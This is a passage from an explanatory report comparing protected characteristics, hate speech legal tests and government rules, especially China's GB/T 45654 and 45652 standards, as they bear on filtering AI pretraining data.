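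Race or ethnic origin appears in almost every row, and religion in most. The lists differ more on other characteristics. Among these countries, only India includes caste. Political opinion is common in the middle column, but in the right-hand column only Australia includes it, and only for violence. No speech list includes occupation, although German courts interpret "sections of the population" to include groups that share a political outlook or a profession. A court in Cologne ruled in 2020 that women also count as such a section.

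The South African entry gives only what the Constitution excludes from free speech. In 2024, President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a hate crimes and hate speech law with a longer list. Japan's 2016 hate speech law imposes no penalties, and it is unusual in protecting one group of people rather than a trait that everybody has. It does not cover the Burakumin, Japanese people who face prejudice because their ancestors belonged to an outcaste class. Japan's parliament passed a separate law on discrimination against them the same year.

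### What companies put on their lists

Companies wrote the best-known industry lists to run social networks, check chatbots or test classifiers, not to filter pretraining data. The lists still matter here because a developer writing a harm taxonomy is likely to consult them, as Mendu and colleagues did with Llama Guard.

| List | Purpose | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's identity labels | Checking a toxicity classifier for bias | Closed: gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, disability |
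| AILuminate | Testing chatbots | No list: "sensitive personal characteristics" |
| Llama Guard (original version) | Checking chatbot conversations | Open: race, colour, religion, national origin, sexual orientation, gender, gender identity, disability |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Flagging text for developers | Closed: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability, caste |
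| Meta's hateful conduct policy | Moderating Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Closed: race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity, serious disease |
| AIR 2024 | Comparing AI policies | Closed: age, race, ethnicity, colour, nationality, geographic region, caste, religion, beliefs, gender, sexual orientation, pregnancy status, disability, health conditions, genetic information, physical characteristics, mental characteristics, predicted personality, social behaviours, occupation |

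For its release of the Civil Comments collection, Jigsaw had raters mark which identities some of the comments mentioned, using 24 labels such as "Muslim", "bisexual" and "other disability". The labels let researchers check whether a classifier gave harmless comments high toxicity scores merely because they mentioned, say, gay people. They record that a comment mentions a group, whether or not it attacks the group, so they are not a list of protected groups. Nationality, age and caste have no label. In the competition that Jigsaw built on this data, it measured bias only for the nine identities with enough examples, which did not include Hindus, Latinos or transgender people.

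AILuminate is a set of safety tests from MLCommons, an industry association that develops benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper introducing it, defines hate as demeaning or dehumanising people on the basis of their "sensitive, personal characteristics". The definition doesn't list these characteristics, but it gives profession, political affiliation and criminal history as examples of what falls outside them, so a chatbot can demean people on those grounds without breaching the hate category. Threats and encouragement of violence come under other categories, whoever the target is. The words "sensitive" and "personal" don't settle less obvious cases, such as caste or immigration status. The benchmark also applies one policy everywhere, which the paper calls a "common-denominator approach to locale".

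Meta's original Llama Guard used a similar phrase, "sensitive personal characteristics", and added eight examples. Later versions adopted MLCommons' categories. OpenAI's moderation tool limits its "hate" label more strictly to listed groups. According to its documentation, hateful text about any other group, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Leaving a group off the list therefore changes the label but may not change the outcome, as long as the developer using the tool acts on both labels. A developer who filtered on the "hate" score alone would keep the hateful text about chess players.

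Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy is the most detailed of these, and it protects some traits less than others. It lists ten protected characteristics, and covers age and occupation only when a post mentions them along with one of the ten. It protects refugees and migrants from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons to insects, but not from calls to exclude them. Sex and sexual orientation are among the ten, but users may still argue that women should not hold certain military, police or teaching jobs, and may call people mentally ill on the basis of their gender or sexual orientation.

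Meta introduced that exception for allegations of mental illness in January 2025, when it rewrote the policy and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". It also dropped specific bans on describing women as household objects and on claiming that a protected group does not exist. The list of ten protected characteristics stayed the same, so comparing only the old and new lists would not have shown that the policy now allowed more attacks on some of the people it covered.

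*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is the closest to an overview of government and company policies on AI. Its researchers read 16 policies from nine AI developers and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, line by line and without using language models. They sorted the risks they found into 314 categories and identified 20 protected characteristics. Some companies named almost all 20, while Google referred more generally to "sensitive or protected characteristics".

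The list is useful for spotting gaps but a poor guide to consensus, because a trait needed only one mention to be included. "Social behaviours" and "predicted personality" look odd next to race and religion, and probably come from the EU's AI Act, which restricts scoring people on their conduct or personality. That restriction is sensible for an automated benefits system, but it is hard to imagine hate speech against people with a particular predicted personality. Political opinion is absent, unless "beliefs" includes it. Poverty is also absent, even though the AI Act prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to their "social or economic situation", a rule the AIR researchers recorded under another heading.

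They also put the 20 characteristics under "discrimination and bias", apart from the categories for hate and toxicity. They combined each characteristic with each kind of discriminatory activity to produce 60 risks. In legal terms, this is an equal-treatment list. A developer who used it to define hateful text would be applying it to speech, and most of the countries in the table above name fewer traits for speech. Some of the sources have since changed. President Trump revoked the American policy, an executive order, in January 2025.

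*AIR 2024* warns that a longer list of prohibited content is not always better. Some categories in Chinese companies' policies, such as "subverting state power", reflect rules that the paper describes as censorship. The paper also found that only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese developers, prohibited offensive language as such. Older pretraining filters that use a word list to remove every page with an obscenity therefore enforce a rule that the other seven developers had not written into their user policies.

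### Why protect one trait and not another

People arguing about these lists repeatedly give four reasons for protecting a trait: people cannot change it, society has oppressed those who have it, it is central to who they are, or it exposes them to violence. These reasons often support different conclusions about the same trait, as with religion, caste, political opinion and occupation.

American law has long included the idea that people should not suffer for what they cannot change. In a 1973 case on sex discrimination, four Supreme Court justices compared sex to race because both were fixed by accident of birth. Caste fits this reasoning well because it is hereditary, and Dalits, whom the system ranks lowest, often still face caste prejudice after converting to Christianity or Islam. Religion does not fit, because people convert, and political opinion and occupation fit even less well.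 Permanence is also not enough by itself, since foot length is permanent and nobody proposes protecting people with long feet. A rule that protects people because they can't help being what they are is also somewhat grudging, because it implies that they would change if they could.

Canada's Supreme Court has partly repaired the argument by including traits that a person could not change without unacceptable harm to their identity. These include religion and, for some people, political opinion, as with a dissident who has gone to prison for her views. The UK's *Equality Act* similarly protects "any religious or philosophical belief". Occupation can be just as central to the identity of a farmer whose family has worked the same land for generations, but many people would happily change jobs for better pay.

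Protecting whatever is central to identity is difficult because beliefs make claims about the world, and other people need to be free to reject them. Unlike being black, Catholicism and socialism include positions that people can refute. Meta tries to solve this by protecting people "rather than concepts or institutions", so a user may ridicule Islam but may not call Muslims vermin. This distinction works in clear cases but is harder to apply when a writer says that anyone who believes a certain doctrine must be stupid, which attacks both the belief and the believers. Centrality also can't separate beliefs that deserve protection from those that don't, because a committed white supremacist may build his life around his creed.

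The strongest argument for protecting caste is its history of oppression. That argument supports protecting religion too, but which religion depends on the place, because a church that dominates one country may be a persecuted minority in another. A developer building one filter for the whole world therefore has to decide whose history counts. The argument also raises a problem with listing traits at all, because past oppression is a reason to protect Dalits but not Brahmins, the priestly caste at the top. India's 1989 law against caste atrocities protects only members of officially listed castes and tribes, against people from outside them. Most speech laws, and Meta's policy, protect dominant and oppressed groups alike, which is easier to defend as equal treatment but gives up part of the historical argument.

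Exposure to violence is the most practical of the four reasons, and it gives the strongest case for protecting political opinion. The drafters of the 1948 Genocide Convention protected national, ethnic, racial and religious groups but left out political ones. Less than twenty years later, the Indonesian army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of people as suspected communists. Some occupations are dangerous for similar reasons. Police in Merseyside, in north-west England, began treating attacks on sex workers as hate crimes in 2006, and Louisiana added police officers and firefighters to its hate crime law in 2016. Critics of laws like Louisiana's say that assaulting a police officer already carries heavier penalties. The wider objection is that exposure to violence would also justify protecting convicted sex offenders, who are often attacked but whom few people would put on a list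 of protected groups. Meta's policy expressly excludes groups described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes.

Caste meets these tests better than the other three traits do, and better than several traits that appear on more lists. Most of the laws in the table omit it, probably more because of where their drafters lived than on principle. The British case suggests that politics matters too. Since 2013 the *Equality Act* has required ministers to make caste an aspect of race by order, but the text in force in April 2026 still did not list it as one. The government announced in 2018 that it would rely on the courts instead, after an employment tribunal judge had found that caste could sometimes count as ethnic origin. Similarly, the committee that monitors ICERD interprets "descent" in the convention as including caste, which India disputes.

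The main objection to protecting political opinion is that it could restrict political debate. Election campaigns are full of contempt for the other side, and a law against stirring up hatred of conservatives or socialists could cover a good deal of it. Australia avoids most of this problem by protecting political opinion only against violence and threats. The objection is weaker for pretraining filters, which punish nobody, but removing every insult aimed at a party's supporters would still remove much of the record of democratic politics. Industry practice is inconsistent. Mendu and colleagues gave a Reddit thread about conservatives as an example of toxic ideological harm, but it would not count as hate under AILuminate's definition.

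Occupation has the weakest claim of the four to be a separate characteristic, but leaving it out altogether would miss some attacks on caste. In parts of South Asia, people still associate cleaning sewers and handling dead animals with Dalits, so an insult about the job can be an insult about caste without naming it. Meta lists references to Dalits as menial labourers among its harmful stereotypes, and it sometimes treats a word as standing for a protected characteristic "based on local nuance". An annotator who doesn't know about the association would read the insult as just a rude remark about cleaners.

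## When speech about a group becomes unlawful

A hostile remark about a protected group is usually lawful, even if the group is on every list of protected groups. Whether it breaks the law depends on the speech standard, the legal test that decides when a state may restrict or punish expression. Under most of these tests, a court may have to consider not only the words but also who was speaking, to whom, with what aim and with what likely result. Legislators and judges devised these tests, and developers don't have to apply them when they build a filter. But harm taxonomies use legal terms such as "incitement" and "hatred", which have much narrower meanings in court than in everyday speech.

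### What the treaties permit and require

Article 19 of the ICCPR gives everyone freedom of expression. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets this freedom in *General comment No. 34* (2011) as including speech that others find deeply offensive. Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict speech only if the restriction passes a three-part test.

The first part is legality. The restriction must come from a law that the public can read and that is precise enough for people to know what they may not say. The law must not leave officials free to decide as they like, and religious or customary rules don't qualify. The second part is a legitimate aim. The state may restrict speech only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. If it relies on morals, it can't take them from a single tradition.

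The last part, necessity and proportionality, leaves the most room for argument. The government has to show a "direct and immediate connection" between the speech and the threat, and it has to use the mildest measure that would work. In one Canadian case, the Committee objected to a ban on advertising in one language because the authorities could have protected the other language without restricting speech. But in another Canadian case, it accepted moving a teacher to a non-teaching post after he published material hostile to a religious community, because the aim was to protect schoolchildren of that faith.

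Article 19 permits states to restrict some expression, but Article 20(2) requires them to prohibit any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Expression is incitement if it urges others to these things, not if it only offends. A law passed to comply with Article 20(2) must still meet the three-part test.

The article leaves open how severe the hatred must be and how close the danger. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, held workshops on the question in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011, and about 45 experts took part in these and a final meeting in Morocco in 2012. Their conclusions, the Rabat Plan of Action, appear in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The experts proposed that courts examine six factors before treating speech as a crime:

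1. Context: the social and political situation at the time.
2. Speaker: the person's position in society, and especially their standing with the audience.
3. Intent: the speaker must mean to incite. Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
4. Content and form: how direct and provocative the speech is, its style, and the arguments it uses.
5. Extent: how publicly, widely and often the speech circulates, and whether the audience has the means to act on it.
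6. Likelihood of harm: a reasonable probability that the speech would lead fairly directly to action against the group, even if nobody has acted yet.

In a one-page summary, OHCHR (2022) treats all six as conditions a statement must meet. That is hard to apply literally, because a speaker's status and the size of an audience are matters of degree. Intent and likelihood work better as conditions, since a court can acquit if it finds either one missing. The other four mostly help a judge decide whether those two are present.

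The Rabat experts also wanted states to distinguish three kinds of speech: criminal speech, speech that justifies only a civil claim or an administrative penalty, and speech that is lawful but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers much of the third kind.

### ICERD and the governments that qualified it

The UN's *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* is stricter. Article 4(a) requires states to punish "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", as well as incitement to racial discrimination, racist violence, incitement to such violence, and support for racist activities, including funding. Read literally, the rule on ideas applies even if the speaker intends no harm and none is likely. But Article 4 also requires states to act "with due regard" to other rights, including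 freedom of expression.

The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, the experts who monitor the convention, has since narrowed this reading. In *General recommendation No. 35* (2013), it advises states to reserve criminal law for serious cases and to consider much the same factors as in the Rabat plan, including the speaker's intention and the risk of harm. Insults and ridicule should be criminal only when they clearly amount to incitement to hatred or discrimination. Controversial ideas in academic or political debate are legitimate if they don't incite hatred, contempt, violence or discrimination.

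A United Nations treaty record lists 182 parties to the convention, but many qualified Article 4 when they joined. The United States refused any obligation to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. France declared that the "due regard" clause released it from having to pass laws incompatible with freedom of expression. The United Kingdom agreed to legislate only as far as it thought necessary, and Malta, Tonga, the Bahamas and Papua New Guinea used very similar wording. Japan accepted the article only as far as its constitution allows. When Australia ratified in 1975, it said it could not yet make all the listed acts offences and would ask Parliament for a law "at the first suitable moment". Canada, Germany, India and South Africa did not qualify the article.

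The disagreement is still open. Human Rights Tracker's *CERD concluding observations 2024, paragraph 20* (2024) records that the committee asked one government to withdraw its declaration and give Article 4 full effect. The United States also has a reservation to Article 20 of the ICCPR. It entered the reservation partly because the Human Rights Committee had interpreted that article broadly in 1983, according to *Freedom of Speech, Expression and Association*, an account of the American position. So a developer who cited either treaty as a worldwide standard for hate speech would be citing a rule that the country with the most AI companies has expressly declined to follow in full.

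### National tests, from imminent violence to ill will

American law makes it hardest for the state to punish a speaker. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally on a farm, where hooded men, some armed, burned a cross. He told the gathering that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio prosecuted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and a court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

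The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and struck down the law. A state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A conditional threat of revenge at an unknown date doesn't meet that test. Hatred of a group is not part of the test, so hateful speech has the same protection as other speech. Separate exceptions, such as the one for serious threats of violence, also apply regardless of the target.

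Canada punishes the promotion of hatred even when the speaker does not call for violence. In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), its Supreme Court considered the case of an Alberta schoolteacher who taught his pupils that Jews were treacherous and had invented the Holocaust to gain sympathy, and who expected them to repeat this in exams. To convict, a court must find that the accused made a statement outside private conversation, that it promoted hatred against an identifiable group, and that he did so wilfully, meaning that he wanted to promote hatred or was practically certain that he would. The law also allowed defences, including truth and, at that time, a good-faith argument on a religious subject.

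Four of the seven judges upheld the law, largely because they defined hatred narrowly, as extreme emotion associated with vilification and detestation. Chief Justice Brian Dickson called hatred the most severe and deeply felt form of opprobrium, and the Rabat experts later used almost the same words.

Germany also requires that the speech be capable of disturbing the public peace, although no disturbance has to follow. Under section 130(1) of its criminal code, the accused must have incited hatred against a protected group, a section of the population or a member of either, called for violent or arbitrary measures against them, or attacked their human dignity by insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming them. *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, by the German anti-discrimination organisation BUG, explains that an earlier version named only sections of the population, and that an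 EU decision required Germany to cover attacks on individual members too.

A Bundestag document on denials of Israel's right to exist notes that section 130 of the German Criminal Code requires a reference to part of Germany's population, which helps explain why such denials rarely fall under it. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are more likely to fall under it. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers, says that they may be criminal when they reinforce resentment of Jews and at least implicitly incite violence. If a statement mixes factual claims with opinion and its status is doubtful, German courts treat it as free expression.

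Some laws don't require proof of the speaker's intent, but these usually lead to civil remedies instead of prison. *Saskatchewan Human Rights Commission v. Whatcott* (2013) concerned leaflets against homosexuality that William Whatcott had delivered to homes in two Canadian cities. The provincial law banned publications that exposed people to hatred, and also those that ridiculed them, belittled them or affronted their dignity. Canada's Supreme Court struck out the words about ridicule and dignity. It kept the ban on exposing people to hatred, which depends on three questions: whether a reasonable person aware of the context would think the publication exposes people to hatred, whether the feeling amounts to detestation or vilification, and whether the likely effect is discrimination or other harm to the group. The court found that two of the four leaflets broke the ban, and that truth was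 no defence.

South Africa's Constitutional Court narrowed a hate speech law in a similar way in *Qwelane v. South African Human Rights Commission* (2021). Jon Qwelane, a newspaper columnist, had compared same-sex marriage to marrying an animal and urged politicians to remove the constitutional protection for sexual orientation. The country's Equality Act prohibited words based on a listed ground, such as sexual orientation, if a reasonable person would take them to show a clear intention to be hurtful, to be harmful or incite harm, or to promote hatred. The Court removed "hurtful" as too vague and replaced the "or" before the last item with "and", so speech must now show a clear intention both to cause or incite harm and to promote hatred. Qwelane's column was still unlawful under the narrower test.

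India's main offence has a lower threshold as written. Section 196 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code in force since July 2024, repeats a rule from the colonial-era code against using words, signs or other means to promote disharmony, enmity, hatred or ill will between religious, caste or other groups. Ill will is a much weaker feeling than the detestation that Canadian law requires. Indian judges have raised the threshold by requiring an intention to cause disorder or enmity and, in a 1997 ruling, the involvement of at least two communities. Section 299 makes it a separate offence to insult a religion or its beliefs with the deliberate and malicious intention of outraging believers' feelings.

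The European Court of Human Rights reviews national decisions instead of applying an offence of its own. Under Article 10 of the European Convention, it asks whether a restriction had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. This test closely resembles the ICCPR's, but the Court gives each government some room, called a margin of appreciation, to judge what its own society needs. The UN Human Rights Committee expressly refuses to allow this margin.

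In hate speech cases, the European Court considers how tense the political situation was, whether the words amounted to a call for violence or a justification of hatred or intolerance, and how likely they were to cause harm. It can skip this examination under Article 17, which denies protection to people who use their rights to destroy the rights of others. In *Norwood v. United Kingdom* (2004), the Court used Article 17 to reject the complaint of a man convicted in Britain for displaying a poster that showed the Twin Towers burning and called for Islam to leave Britain. The outcome of a case therefore depends on whether the judges choose to apply Article 17.

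### Offences that only some states have

States disagree most about speech on history, religion, rulers and sexuality. Here the law in one country may punish what another protects.

Germany makes it an offence to publicly deny or play down the Holocaust in a manner capable of disturbing the peace. German courts treat denial as a false statement of fact, which according to *JUSTICE* falls outside the constitutional protection for opinions. In October 2022 the Bundestag also made it an offence to deny or grossly trivialise other genocides and war crimes in a way likely to incite hatred or violence. Hohmann's *Der blinde Passagier in der Gesetzgebung* criticises the lack of transparency, because members added the offence to a routine bill on the criminal records register and voted at about half past ten at night.

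International bodies accept such laws only in part. The UN Human Rights Committee opposes penalties for opinions about historical facts, and the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination says denial should be punished only when it clearly incites racial hatred or violence. The European Court of Human Rights usually refuses to protect Holocaust denial. But in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), it ruled that Swiss courts should not have convicted a Turkish politician for calling the Armenian genocide "an international lie", because he had not incited hatred of Armenians. In 2005, a Turkish court convicted the Armenian journalist Hrant Dink of denigrating Turkishness in articles about Armenian identity. A developer who removed everything that Switzerland or Turkey had punished would therefore remove speech from both sides of the dispute.

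Blasphemy laws protect a belief or a sacred figure rather than believers. Pakistan's penal code allows a death sentence for insulting the Prophet Muhammad, while England abolished its blasphemy offence in 2008. The Rabat experts urged every state to repeal such laws because they stifle debate about religion, and because governments often use them against religious minorities and atheists. The European Court is more lenient toward these laws, and in 2018 it upheld Austria's fine on a woman who had suggested in a seminar that Muhammad was a paedophile.

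Laws against insulting a ruler also restrict what people can publish about politics, though they have less to do with protected groups. Thailand punishes each insult to the king, queen, heir or regent with three to fifteen years in prison. The Human Rights Committee has objected to such laws in general, saying that heads of state are legitimate targets of criticism and that their rank should not bring heavier penalties.

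Russia's ban on "propaganda" about homosexuality restricts speech that supports a minority many other countries protect. In 2013 the parliament banned such material for children, and in 2022 it extended the ban to all ages. The law covers favourable or neutral portrayals and does not require insult, hatred or a call to action. In *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), the European Court found that the 2013 law violated free expression and encouraged prejudice. The UN committee had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about a regional law, under which a court had fined a woman for displaying, near a school, posters that said homosexuality was normal.

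### One sentence under five laws

Suppose a shopkeeper writes on his public blog that the followers of a minority religion are greedy and dishonest by nature. He uses no slur, proposes no action and makes no claim about what the religion teaches. A few hundred people read the post. Some of the religion's followers live in his country, and there has been no recent violence against them.

In the United States the post is plainly lawful. It doesn't meet the first element of the *Brandenburg* test for incitement, because the shopkeeper doesn't direct his readers to do anything, let alone break the law, so a court wouldn't need to ask how likely they were to act.

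In Germany the post is probably lawful too, but the case for prosecution would be stronger. The law protects the group, and the shopkeeper has insulted it. The outcome would depend on whether he had incited hatred or attacked human dignity. German courts generally require more than contempt to find incitement to hatred, and to find an attack on dignity they look for a denial that the group's members have a right to live as equals in the community. Calling people dishonest by nature comes close to such a denial but most likely falls short. If he had added that they did not deserve to be treated as human beings, a conviction would be much more likely.

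The deciding element in Canada's criminal law is the strength of the hatred. To convict the shopkeeper, a court would have to find that he wanted to promote detestation of the group or knew he almost certainly would. One sentence about greed is probably closer to disdain. Keegstra made similar accusations about Jews, but he made them for years, to children he taught, as part of a theory that blamed Jews for most of the world's evils.

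The outcome in South Africa is harder to predict. Before 2021, a complainant would have had a good chance of winning by arguing that the post showed a clear intention to be hurtful. Now the tribunal would ask whether a reasonable reader would find a clear intention to promote hatred and also to harm the group or incite others to harm it. The deciding element is harm. An unfavourable generalisation that doesn't propose excluding people probably isn't enough, but harm can include damage to a group's social standing, so another judge might disagree.

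The shopkeeper would be most at risk in India. A complainant could say that the post promotes ill will between the religious minority and everyone else, and the police can arrest him for this offence without a warrant. A conviction would depend on intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove from one sentence. Section 299 fits less well because he insulted the believers and not their religion.

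If a government minister says the same sentence on national television the day after a riot against the group, the context, speaker and extent all change, and harm becomes much more likely. The case for punishment becomes stronger everywhere except the United States, where it doesn't change because the minister still hasn't directed anyone to act. A filter that processes only the sentence would score it the same in both cases.

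### Whether these laws reduce harm

Supporters of hate speech laws argue that speech can lead to violence, and some of the best evidence comes from Rwanda. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive RTLM, a radio station that called for the killing of Tutsis, with villages where hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 10 percent of participation in the 1994 genocide. Incitement of this kind is a crime nearly everywhere. UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* notes that the Genocide Convention and the statute of the International Criminal Court both cover "direct and public incitement to commit genocide".

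The study shows that speech can cause violence, but not that a law would have prevented it, especially since people close to the government backed the station. There is less evidence about the effects of laws. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz examined the 2017 German law that made large platforms remove clearly illegal posts. They found that attacks on refugees fell slightly more in towns where more people used far-right social media. This is encouraging, but the law applied to companies, so the result doesn't show whether prosecuting individual speakers works.

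Supporters also point to a harm that hate crime statistics miss. The majority in *Keegstra* argued that hate propaganda humiliates the people it describes and can make them withdraw from public life. If so, a law may do some good even without preventing any assaults. In her dissent, Justice Beverley McLachlin replied that Germany had enforced similar laws before Hitler came to power. Her example is a fair warning against relying on such laws, but it is weak evidence about what they achieved, because so many things contributed to the Nazis' rise.

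The evidence that governments misuse these laws is broader. The Rabat plan drew on experts from different regions and legal traditions, many of whom favoured some restrictions, yet it describes a pervasive pattern of authorities failing to prosecute real incitement while using vague laws to persecute minorities. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which wants states to punish racist speech, has also warned that broad restrictions have harmed the groups its convention protects. Neither the experts nor the committee counted cases, so their findings don't show how common misuse is compared with proper use.

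Democracies with independent courts have produced cases of this kind as well. In 1967 a British court jailed the black activist Michael X for a year under a new race relations law, for a speech that stirred up hatred of white people. French courts convicted activists of inciting discrimination for asking supermarket customers to boycott Israeli goods. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Baldassi v. France* (2020) that the convictions violated the activists' freedom of expression. The ruling came more than a decade after the protests, so the activists had little practical protection in the meantime.

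German politicians are having a similar argument. In a 2025 interview listed in a paper by the Bundestag's research service, the criminal law scholar Tatjana Hörnle said that criminal law should not act as a supreme moral authority. *Meinungsfreiheit schützen* (Peterka, Brandner and colleagues), a parliamentary motion from the far-right party AfD, calls for more transparency and proportionality in prosecutions under section 130. AfD has an obvious interest, since the offence covers some of what its members say about migrants. That is a reason to check its examples carefully, but more transparency would help both sides test their claims.

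Many human rights experts would keep these laws but narrow them. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur* advises states to define prohibited speech strictly and to make it criminal only in the gravest situations. This advice fits the evidence fairly well, because the best evidence of harm concerns explicit calls for violence and sustained campaigns against a group, while many of the worst abuses of these laws involve broad offences such as blasphemy. A government that controls its courts could still abuse a narrowly defined law.

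After the genocide, Rwanda's government passed laws against denying or minimising it and against "genocide ideology". When the opposition leader Victoire Ingabire returned from exile in 2010, she said at the national memorial that Hutu victims deserved to be remembered too. The Supreme Court later sentenced her to 15 years in prison for conspiracy and for minimising the genocide. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression.

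## Government rules on what training data may contain

A few governments have rules about the text that companies use to train models. China's government defines the categories of harm itself. The European Union lets companies define harm but requires them to publish a summary of their training data, including a short description of how they kept out illegal content. The US federal government sets conditions for the language models its agencies buy.

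### China's list of risks

China's main document on training data is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard applies to companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public. An appendix lists 31 risks. Two, inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance, apply only to the finished service. The other 29 define the "illegal and unhealthy information" that companies must filter out of training data.

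Eight of the 29 come under the heading of socialist core values. The first is inciting people to subvert state power, and others include harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination, five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets, and the last seven involve violations of individuals' privacy, reputation and similar interests. A page of racist abuse, a pirated novel and an essay calling for the end of one-party rule could therefore all count towards the same total.

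The standard lists eight grounds of discrimination: ethnicity, belief, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation and health. These match the grounds in China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, which requires companies to prevent discrimination when they select training data. A ninth entry covers "other types of discriminatory content", so the list is open-ended. The standard doesn't mention sexual orientation, gender identity, disability, language, caste or political opinion. "Health" might cover disability and "belief" might cover political opinion, but the standard doesn't define either word.

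Of the eight grounds, occupation appears in none of the speech laws compared earlier, and regional origin appears in few lists of any kind. Including regional origin makes sense in China, where people from Henan province, for example, are a common target of insults and have trouble getting some jobs.

Most of the appendix entries are only a few words long. The appendix gives companies no test for "harming the national image" or for discrimination like the tests courts use for incitement. Each company has to write its own rules for the people who label examples, and those rules should cover all 31 risks. Companies therefore decide most of what falls within the categories the state has chosen.

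Companies also choose most of the keywords. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each of the nine types of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so a company can distribute the other 7,500 as it likes. A company concerned mainly with politics could include only 100 keywords on gender discrimination. The standard requires no keywords for commercial violations or individual rights, although the company's classifiers are supposed to cover them.

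### How the Chinese checks work

The standard tests training data at several points. The figures for the finished data come from its reference methods for safety assessment.

| Check | What the company or assessor examines | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | A random sample from each source | Do not collect the source if more than 5 percent is illegal or unhealthy |
| After collection | A random sample of what the company collected from each source | Do not train on the source if more than 5 percent is illegal or unhealthy |
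| Finished data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks |
| Finished data, by software | At least 10 percent of the data of each type | At least 98 percent must be free of the listed risks |

Between the source checks and the final ones, the company has to filter all the data with keywords, classifiers, spot checks or other methods. A source that is 5 percent bad may enter the collection, but a corpus made up entirely of such sources would fail both final checks, so the company could not safely skip the filtering. A company can pass the final hand check with 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. At that rate, a corpus of a billion documents would contain 40 million that the taxonomy prohibits, though the company would also have to pass the software check, which allows a lower rate.

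The 5 percent rule has a much larger effect on individual websites. Suppose the local newspaper that reported the football supporter's fine has 50,000 pages online, and a check flags 6 percent of them, or 3,000 pages. The company has to leave out the whole site, including the 47,000 pages that were not flagged. If the check had flagged 5 percent, the company could have collected the site, removed 2,500 pages and kept the other 47,500.

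The rules themselves require this over-removal, so even a perfect classifier would not save the 47,000 pages. The practical case for the rule is that it is easy to apply, and that a site with a lot of prohibited text probably has more that the page-level filter would miss. But a newspaper that covers crime and politics is more likely to exceed the limit than a gardening site, especially if the check counts reports about hatred as hatred.

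Chance also affects the result, because the standard does not set a sample size. If 6 percent of a site's pages are bad and a company checks 100 at random, it will find five or fewer bad pages, and pass the site, about 44 percent of the time. With a sample of 1,000 pages, the site would pass about 10 percent of the time.

The company can affect the result by choosing what to count as a source. Under the standard, a source can be a domain name, a data provider or an open-source dataset. If the newspaper is part of a dataset drawn from millions of websites, its 6 percent barely changes the dataset's average, and its acceptable pages can stay. A developer that crawls the web itself may therefore have to drop a site that a competitor can keep by downloading a ready-made dataset.

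The standard recommends testing finished models for overcaution with at least 500 questions they should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, ethnicity, history, gender and health. It has no similar test for training data, so a company that deleted every page mentioning a minority could still pass the content checks.

### The companion standard for pretraining data

A second standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day and covers only pretraining and fine-tuning data. The final Chinese text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). The standard uses the same 29 risks instead of its own harm taxonomy and repeats the 5 percent rule, but it includes the 96 and 98 percent figures in its main text, as part of the test for compliance,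 instead of in an appendix.

The standard's most useful additions concern language. For text, companies need a list of ambiguous terms as well as a keyword library and a classifier. They must also build a separate keyword library and classifier for each language in their data, so they could not comply by translating everything into English and running a single filter such as HarmFormer. The standard recommends methods that account for each language's grammar and context. However, it sets no minimum quality for these tools, so a poor classifier for Uyghur or Tibetan would apparently satisfy it.

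The final version differs from the 2024 draft, which is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025). The draft had its own copy of the 29 risks, and its requirements included an appendix on keyword libraries. The final version drops that appendix and sets no minimum number of keywords, so the figure of 10,000 remains only as guidance in the main standard. Other requirements became stricter. In the final version, assessors must examine at least 1,000 processed items for records of risky content, up from 100 in the draft.

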